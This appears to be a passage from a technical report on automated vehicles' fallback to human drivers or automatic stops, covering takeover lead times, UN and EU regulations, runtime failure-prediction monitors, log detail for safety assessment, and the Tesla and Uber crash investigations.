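A lead time long enough for 99.9% of drivers is eight seconds longer than one long enough for the average driver. Even then, if a fleet made 10,000 takeover requests a day, about ten drivers would respond too late.

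This calculation only illustrates the effect of the skew, and the real tail may be longer. Participants who never responded do not appear in the published averages, and a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all. Zhang and colleagues say that their data cannot show which time budget is safe. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may feel less danger and so less need to hurry. But most participants went through several conditions, and practice makes people faster, while a driver on the road may not have had a takeover request for months.

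### Hands on the wheel

These experiments measure the time until the driver's first action, which may be the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. They also describe one earlier review that considered less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that concluded ten seconds seemed adequate.

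The automated car in the fog might ask its driver to take over as soon as the parked car comes into view, 100 metres ahead. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs 2.72 seconds to take over has 18 metres left and hits the parked car at about 26 m/s, even if they brake firmly at once. If the car instead asks when the fog starts to thicken, the driver has time to look up, understand the situation and slow down. The driver may not see any further through the fog than the car's cameras do, so handing over control without slowing down may achieve little.

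Warning drivers early about a takeover is therefore more useful than making the request more striking. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles to give drivers enough time. They also advise against using handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

### Too many warnings

When the fallback is a person, every false alarm interrupts them, about every 17 minutes at the earlier example's rate of 3.6 an hour. A driver who has looked up from a book ten times for nothing may respond more slowly the eleventh time. Seshia and colleagues pointed out this danger. Drivers in the experiments took over faster the second time, which shows that practice helps, but the experiments didn't measure how drivers respond after a long series of needless requests.

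Two levels of warning, like those of Ríos Insua and colleagues, may reduce the problem. A quiet notice that fog is thickening could prompt the driver to put the phone down, and the car would request a takeover only if the forecast worsened. The notice might remove most of the delay caused by holding a device, and it inconveniences the driver little if it is mistaken.

### When the driver must take over: UN Regulation No. 157

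*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at Level 3. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. A 2022 proposal raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes, according to the summary in *UN R157* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. These changes took effect in January 2023.

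The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the transition demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. While it waits, it keeps driving and must still respond to an imminent collision.

The timing of the demand depends on whether the event is planned, meaning that the system knows about it in advance, as with the end of the motorway. For a planned event, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds travels 361 metres, then another 163 metres while it brakes at 4 m/s², the normal limit for the manoeuvre. The demand must therefore come at least 524 metres before the event, or 14.5 seconds at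 that speed. A map can provide most of the prediction this requires.

An unplanned event is one the system does not know about in advance, such as roadworks or bad weather. The rule requires the system to detect the event and issue the demand when it does, but sets no minimum lead time. A car travelling at 30 m/s that detects roadworks 200 metres ahead will reach them in 6.7 seconds, before the ten seconds are over. If the driver has not responded by then, the system has to handle the roadworks itself.

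The ten seconds are longer than most takeover times in the experiments, but shorter than the slowest ones without time pressure. To reduce one cause of delay, the regulation also requires whatever the driver is watching on the car's built-in displays to be switched off when a transition demand begins, as UNECE explains. This requirement does not cover a phone in the driver's hand.

### When the car must stop by itself: the EU rules

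*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes, as well as cars that park themselves. The vehicle must recognise the limits of its ODD, including rain, fog, light and road markings, and respond when any ODD condition is no longer met. It must also be able to "anticipate exits from the ODD". This explicitly requires prediction, but the regulation does not specify how many seconds ahead or how reliably the vehicle must predict an exit.

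When the vehicle reaches the boundary of its ODD, it has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and come to a stop. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure. Stopping from 30 m/s at that rate takes 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres. A vehicle that starts braking when visibility falls to its limit of 100 metres is outside its ODD for the whole manoeuvre. If visibility is falling by one metre a second, the vehicle would have to start braking at about 108 metres to stop before leaving its ODD. The regulation requires anticipation but also places the manoeuvre at the boundary, so it is unclear whether the vehicle should start braking at the boundary or early enough to stop before it.

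The EU rules do not rely on a driver as a fallback while the vehicle is moving. A car with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only at a standstill. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre once the car has stopped, or request a minimal risk manoeuvre, but may not drive the car.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated parking in March 2026. The car may travel at no more than 30 km/h, from which it can stop in about nine metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². The amendment also covers one kind of false alarm. If a temporary positioning error makes the car appear to have left its ODD, and the system then confirms that it is still inside, the car may continue without making a minimal risk stop.

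### The new UN regulation and China's standard

As of December 2026, the UN regulation on automated driving systems that passed a vote in June is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough) and monitoring of vehicles in use. A manufacturer will therefore have to justify its warning times, and much will depend on how closely authorities examine predictions of an ODD exit.

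Guidance on what a system should do outside its ODD was still under discussion in the summer of 2026. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". This distinguishes leaving the ODD from breaking a driving rule.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, in July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the person responsible for taking over from a Level 3 system fails to do so, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it. This rule covers the response to a failed takeover and does not require the car to predict anything.

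### Can a person be the fallback at all?

Some people will always react too slowly, and the car cannot predict whether its current driver will. On this view, a person should never be the only fallback at short notice, and the vehicle must be able to reach a safe stop itself. The experiments support this for sudden events, as do the crashes with distracted drivers in Ríos Insua and colleagues' simulation.

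The argument is much weaker for events that the car can foresee by a minute or more. Most drivers can put down a newspaper and take over before a motorway exit, and a person can often continue where the system would have to stop. A stationary car in a motorway lane also endangers everyone behind it. Under Regulation No. 157, the system first asks the driver to take over, then stops the car if nobody responds. This gives a slow driver a second chance, but the car needs enough warning for both steps.

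The following figures are for a car travelling at 30 m/s that has to stop before an obstacle or the end of its ODD. The first two rows include half a second of delay.

| Fallback | Lead time needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automatic braking at 6 m/s² | 3.0 s | 90 m |
| Automatic stop at 4 m/s² | 4.3 s | 128 m |
| Ten seconds for the driver, then a stop at 4 m/s² | 13.8 s | 413 m |
| The same, but slowing at 1 m/s² during the ten seconds | 10.0 s | 300 m |

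Stopping without involving the driver reduces the warning needed by more than nine seconds, but the car still needs over four seconds to stop gently. Slowing down while waiting for the driver reduces the warning needed by almost four seconds and makes any collision in the meantime less severe.

A stop in the lane needs the least warning but may leave the car in a dangerous place. The EU regulation requires the car to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. If the nearest lay-by is 600 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 20 seconds' warning and must be able to drive safely until it gets there. If dense fog has already blinded its sensors, it cannot drive there safely, and stopping in the lane may be the only option.

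## Road evidence: recorded failures and crash investigations

Companies that test automated cars on public roads put a safety driver behind the wheel. When the driver takes over, the car has already recorded the preceding seconds with real sensors in real traffic. Crashes are also recorded, but there are far fewer of them, and public agencies examine them one by one.

### Learning from takeovers

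A disengagement is when automated driving ends and a person takes control. It is automatic if the car's safety checks trigger it and manual if the safety driver intervenes. Early work on predicting failures did not use disengagements. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a camera-based driving model on recordings of human drivers and counted a failure whenever the model's manoeuvre differed from the human's. They then trained a predictor of these failures, reasoning that they are more likely in conditions such as complex junctions or bad weather.

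*Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used real disengagements that BMW research vehicles recorded over three months. Its program treated the car as a black box and needed only the car's movements and the number of objects the car had detected. The program predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with an accuracy of more than 80%.

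*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, gives the fullest account. Six months of BMW test drives around Munich, in sun, rain, fog and snow, provided 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and added an equal number of randomly chosen ten-second recordings from drives without one, for about 14 hours of driving in total.

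The simplest of Kuhn's monitors uses five quantities, measured ten times a second: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and turning rate. A neural network takes three seconds of these measurements and estimates the probability of a failure. Because single estimates are noisy, the monitor averages those of the last three seconds, which delays the alarm. If the network's estimate jumped from 0 to 1, the average would take 1.4 seconds to pass the alarm threshold of 0.45, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 19 metres in that time.

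*Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2021) instead used as its input the series of paths that the car planned to drive, since a plan already contains information about the future. A third monitor used four black-and-white camera images taken one second apart, subtracted each from the next and combined the three results into a single picture. Unchanged areas such as the road surface mostly disappeared, while a car cutting in from the right stood out.

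| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The car's movements | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

Half the recordings ended in a disengagement, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The combined monitor predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version that combined only the images and the car's movements. It was more than 85% accurate seven seconds ahead but had a false positive rate of 20%. The Technical University of Munich's press release, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, reports the 85% accuracy but not the false positive rate.

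### What the seven seconds mean

Each recording lasts ten seconds and the monitor needs three seconds of data, so the earliest possible warning in this design is seven seconds before a disengagement. The test therefore cannot show whether the monitor could have warned earlier with longer recordings. Labels apply to whole recordings, so every window from a recording that ended in a disengagement counts as a failure, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

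The movement data show that, on average, the cars drove more slowly in the recordings that ended in a disengagement and began to brake harder about six seconds before it. Seven seconds before the disengagement, this harder braking had not started, yet the monitor was still right more than 75% of the time. It was probably detecting difficult places, such as busy junctions, more than emergencies already developing. Its errors fit this explanation, since it tended to miss disengagements at higher speeds and to raise false alarms when a car was driving slowly without trouble. It also did badly on left turns.

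Random selection compares many recordings of difficult traffic with recordings of easy driving. A harder test would compare drives through the same junction, some with a takeover and some without. An alarm that indicates a difficult place would be better used to notify the driver quietly than to brake.

The balanced test also makes the monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be on the road. If one ten-second stretch in 100 ended in a takeover, or about one every 17 minutes, a monitor with 86% detection and a 15% false alarm rate would be correct in only about one alarm in 18.

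A disengagement is not necessarily a violation either. Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have led to a crash, but uses them because real crashes are rare. For automatic disengagements, the monitor predicts when the car's existing safety checks will trigger, which gives the driver more time but finds no danger that those checks would have missed. Manual disengagements are more valuable because the car would have kept driving.

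Later work tries to sort disengagements by cause. *DRARL* (2025) generates 1,000 possible futures for each nearby road user and checks whether the road user's actual behavior was extremely unlikely (probability below 0.01%), as when a pedestrian seems about to yield and then speeds up. The method correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 frames from "casual" disengagements, which do not point to a failure of the driving policy. It is meant to improve the driving policy, but the same sorting could remove misleading examples from a monitor's training data.

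These error rates apply to one manufacturer's prototypes on roads near one city. A software update that changed where the cars fail would require new recordings, which a company that keeps testing collects anyway.

### Prediction errors that matter

Automated cars often predict other people's movements wrongly, usually without consequence. If a car that was expected to go straight on turns away from the automated car's lane, the road is clearer than predicted. If it turns into the lane, the automated car may be following a dangerous plan. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor designed to raise an alarm only in the second case.

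The monitor uses the planner's cost function, which gives a higher value to worse situations, such as being close to another vehicle. For each nearby road user, the car samples $M$ possible futures and calculates their costs. As events unfold, the monitor calculates the actual cost and raises an alarm if at most $n$ of the $M$ predicted costs are higher.

Farid and colleagues call a situation an anomaly if the actual cost lies in the top share $p$ of the predicted distribution. In their proof, a false positive is an alarm without such an anomaly, whether or not a crash would have followed. Its probability is at most

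$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{M}{i} p^i (1-p)^{M-i}$$

With 59 sampled futures, $n = 0$ and $p$ = 5%, this is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. The monitor then raises an alarm only if the actual outcome is at least as bad as the worst of the 59 predictions. The two limits always add up to 100%, so the limit on missed anomalies is 95.2%. The proof can give a strong guarantee against only one of the two kinds of error.

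The researchers tested the monitor on 260 driving scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. The test was partly a simulation, because their own planner controlled the automated car and other vehicles could react to it. They divided the scenarios into 2,568 prediction periods and judged by eye, without looking at the costs, which ones contained a harmful prediction error. They found one in only 3.5% of the periods. The last column of the table is calculated from the published error rates.

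| Monitor | False alarms | Harmful errors missed | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost against predicted costs | 8.4% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Time-to-collision | 17.3% | 13.7% | 15% |
| Reachability, assuming hostile drivers | 23.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Unlikely movements, harmful or not | 45.9% | 24.5% | 6% |

Taking the consequences of an error into account made a large difference. The monitor in the last row, which reacts to any surprising movement, was wrong far more often. Even so, nearly three quarters of the best monitor's alarms were false. The researchers chose each threshold on the same data they used for this comparison, so the rates would probably be somewhat worse in a new test.

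With the threshold instead set from the formula, aiming to miss at most 5% of anomalies, the monitor missed 13.9% of the harmful errors. This does not contradict the proof, because the person labelling the data counted more errors as harmful than those in the top 5% of costs. The best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35%.

In a second test, on 3,890 collision-free periods of human driving, the monitor flagged 5% to 7%, depending on its setting. Time-to-collision flagged 17.4%, and the test for unlikely movements flagged 58.5%. Some of the flagged scenes were close encounters, including one in which a pedestrian moved quickly towards the car when the program had predicted they would stand still.

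Farid and colleagues report no lead times. Their monitor reacts to a prediction error after someone has started to do something unexpected, so it can warn only of what that error may lead to. Kuhn's monitors can warn earlier, but their alarms do not identify what is about to go wrong.

### Whether a monitor needs to see inside

Both approaches work without access to the driving software's internal values. Many other monitors use those values, on the assumption that they reveal problems not visible in the output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this assumption on recorded drives. One task was to flag errors in a lane map that a program draws from camera images, and the other was to flag planned paths with an average error of more than two metres.

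Each result below is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Monitor using internal values | Monitor using visible data |
|---|---|---|
| Lane map | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Planned path | 0.868 | 0.924 |

The visible data for the lane map were the map and its confidence values. Those for the planned path were the car's movements, the driving command and the path. Adding the internal values to the visible data did not clearly improve results in either task.

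The second comparison could be circular, because the error is calculated from the planned path, which the monitor also receives. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with other kinds of failure, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road. The monitor had no data on where the other road users or the edge were, but the internal values still did not clearly help.

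This supports black-box monitoring, but the monitors judged single frames, so the results cover errors in the current output, not how many seconds of warning a driver would get. A monitor that ranks risk well can also miss many errors. After the visible-data monitor rejected the 40% of lane maps it ranked riskiest, 23% of the rest still had an average error of more than half a metre.

### What a log has to record

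An operator can assess a monitor in use from the monitor's own record, but only if that record is detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record a monitor's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed alarms.

In an invented example, an assessor is 90% sure that a monitor is good. A good monitor raises a false alarm in one check in 1,000 and misses a danger in one check in a million. A bad monitor makes each kind of error once in 1,000 checks. On the next check, the monitor makes an error.

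| Entry in the log | Probability that the monitor is good |
|---|---|
| "Error" | 82% |
| "False alarm" | 90% |
| "Missed alarm" | 0.9% |

If the error was a missed alarm, the assessor should lose nearly all confidence in the monitor, but with only the vaguer log, the assessor remains fairly confident.

Salako and Muhammad analyse the problem with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest confidence compatible with them. The missing detail has no effect until the monitor makes an error, but can matter greatly after that. In one example, a monitor completes about 900 billion checks without an error and then makes one. If the log shows the type of error, the assessor needs about ten trillion further error-free checks to regain 95% confidence. If the log omits the type, about a thousandth as many seem to be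 enough.

For a fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night with ten checks a second, that is the difference between about three years and just over a day. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of further checks would restore the confidence of an assessor who knows the type. These figures illustrate the method and do not describe any real fleet.

A cautious method does not make up for a vague log, because its result is cautious only relative to the evidence it receives. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the result for every possible combination of errors and use the lowest. For two errors of unknown type, the possible combinations are two false alarms, two missed alarms, or one of each.

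A good log must also include the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data from before each decision. Without that data, nobody can reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked. Even with a complete log, successive checks are not independent, since a car on an empty motorway can pass thousands in a row without meeting a danger. When Salako and Muhammad accounted for this dependence, the lowest justifiable confidence first rose as error-free checks accumulated and later fell, because a long run without errors may only mean that the conditions were easy.

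### Tesla's visibility warnings

Incomplete records have also affected an official investigation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been examining crashes in poor visibility that involved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and it relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. A separate function, which Tesla calls degradation detection, is a runtime monitor for one operating condition. It is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and to warn the driver.

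NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it closed the evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The document closing the evaluation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. The document opening the engineering analysis, which has the same title and year, extends the inquiry to about 3.2 million vehicles.

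In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency names glare and "airborne obscurants", which would include fog, smoke and dust. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system failed to detect the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and the monitor both depended on the cameras, so the same glare or fog could affect them both.

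The documents do not distinguish missed alarms from late ones, and they give no times in seconds. The two faults need different remedies. A monitor that cannot detect fog needs better detection or another sensor, while one that detects it too late might only need a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

Tesla started to develop an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and its analysis implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare. As of March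 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about the warning system "both as originally deployed and later updated". In the engineering analysis, it will examine how well the updated system detects poor visibility, what warnings drivers receive and which cars can use the update. It will also analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. The findings are preliminary, and neither document orders a recall or concludes that the system caused a particular crash.

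Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these nine crashes because the documents do not state how far people drove with FSD in fog or glare, or how often the system warned them in time. A timely warning that prevents a crash produces no crash report, so the investigation mostly contains the monitor's failures. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

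### The Tempe crash

The public record does give the times for one earlier crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
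| 5.2 s | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 s | The system plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 s | The system predicts a collision, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
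| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow down |

The car was travelling at about 19 m/s and first detected Herzberg more than 100 metres away. With half a second's delay and braking at 6 m/s², it needed about 2.1 seconds of lead time to stop, and the sensors provided more than twice that.

The software lost most of the time in recognizing the pedestrian. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as stationary or as moving along another lane. By the time it predicted a collision, braking at 6 m/s² could not have stopped the car in time, even if it had begun immediately.

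The one-second pause before braking was a separate fault. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent needless emergency braking after false alarms. If the car had braked at 6 m/s² as soon as it predicted the collision, it would have reached the point of impact at about 10 m/s, rather than the roughly 17 m/s at which it hit Herzberg. Removing the pause would have made the collision much less severe, but only earlier recognition would have given the car enough time to stop.

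The fallback was the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and braked only after the impact. The safety board named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The pause delayed the audible alert as well as the brakes. Without the pause, the driver would have had 1.2 seconds' warning, less than half the average takeover time in the simulator experiments.
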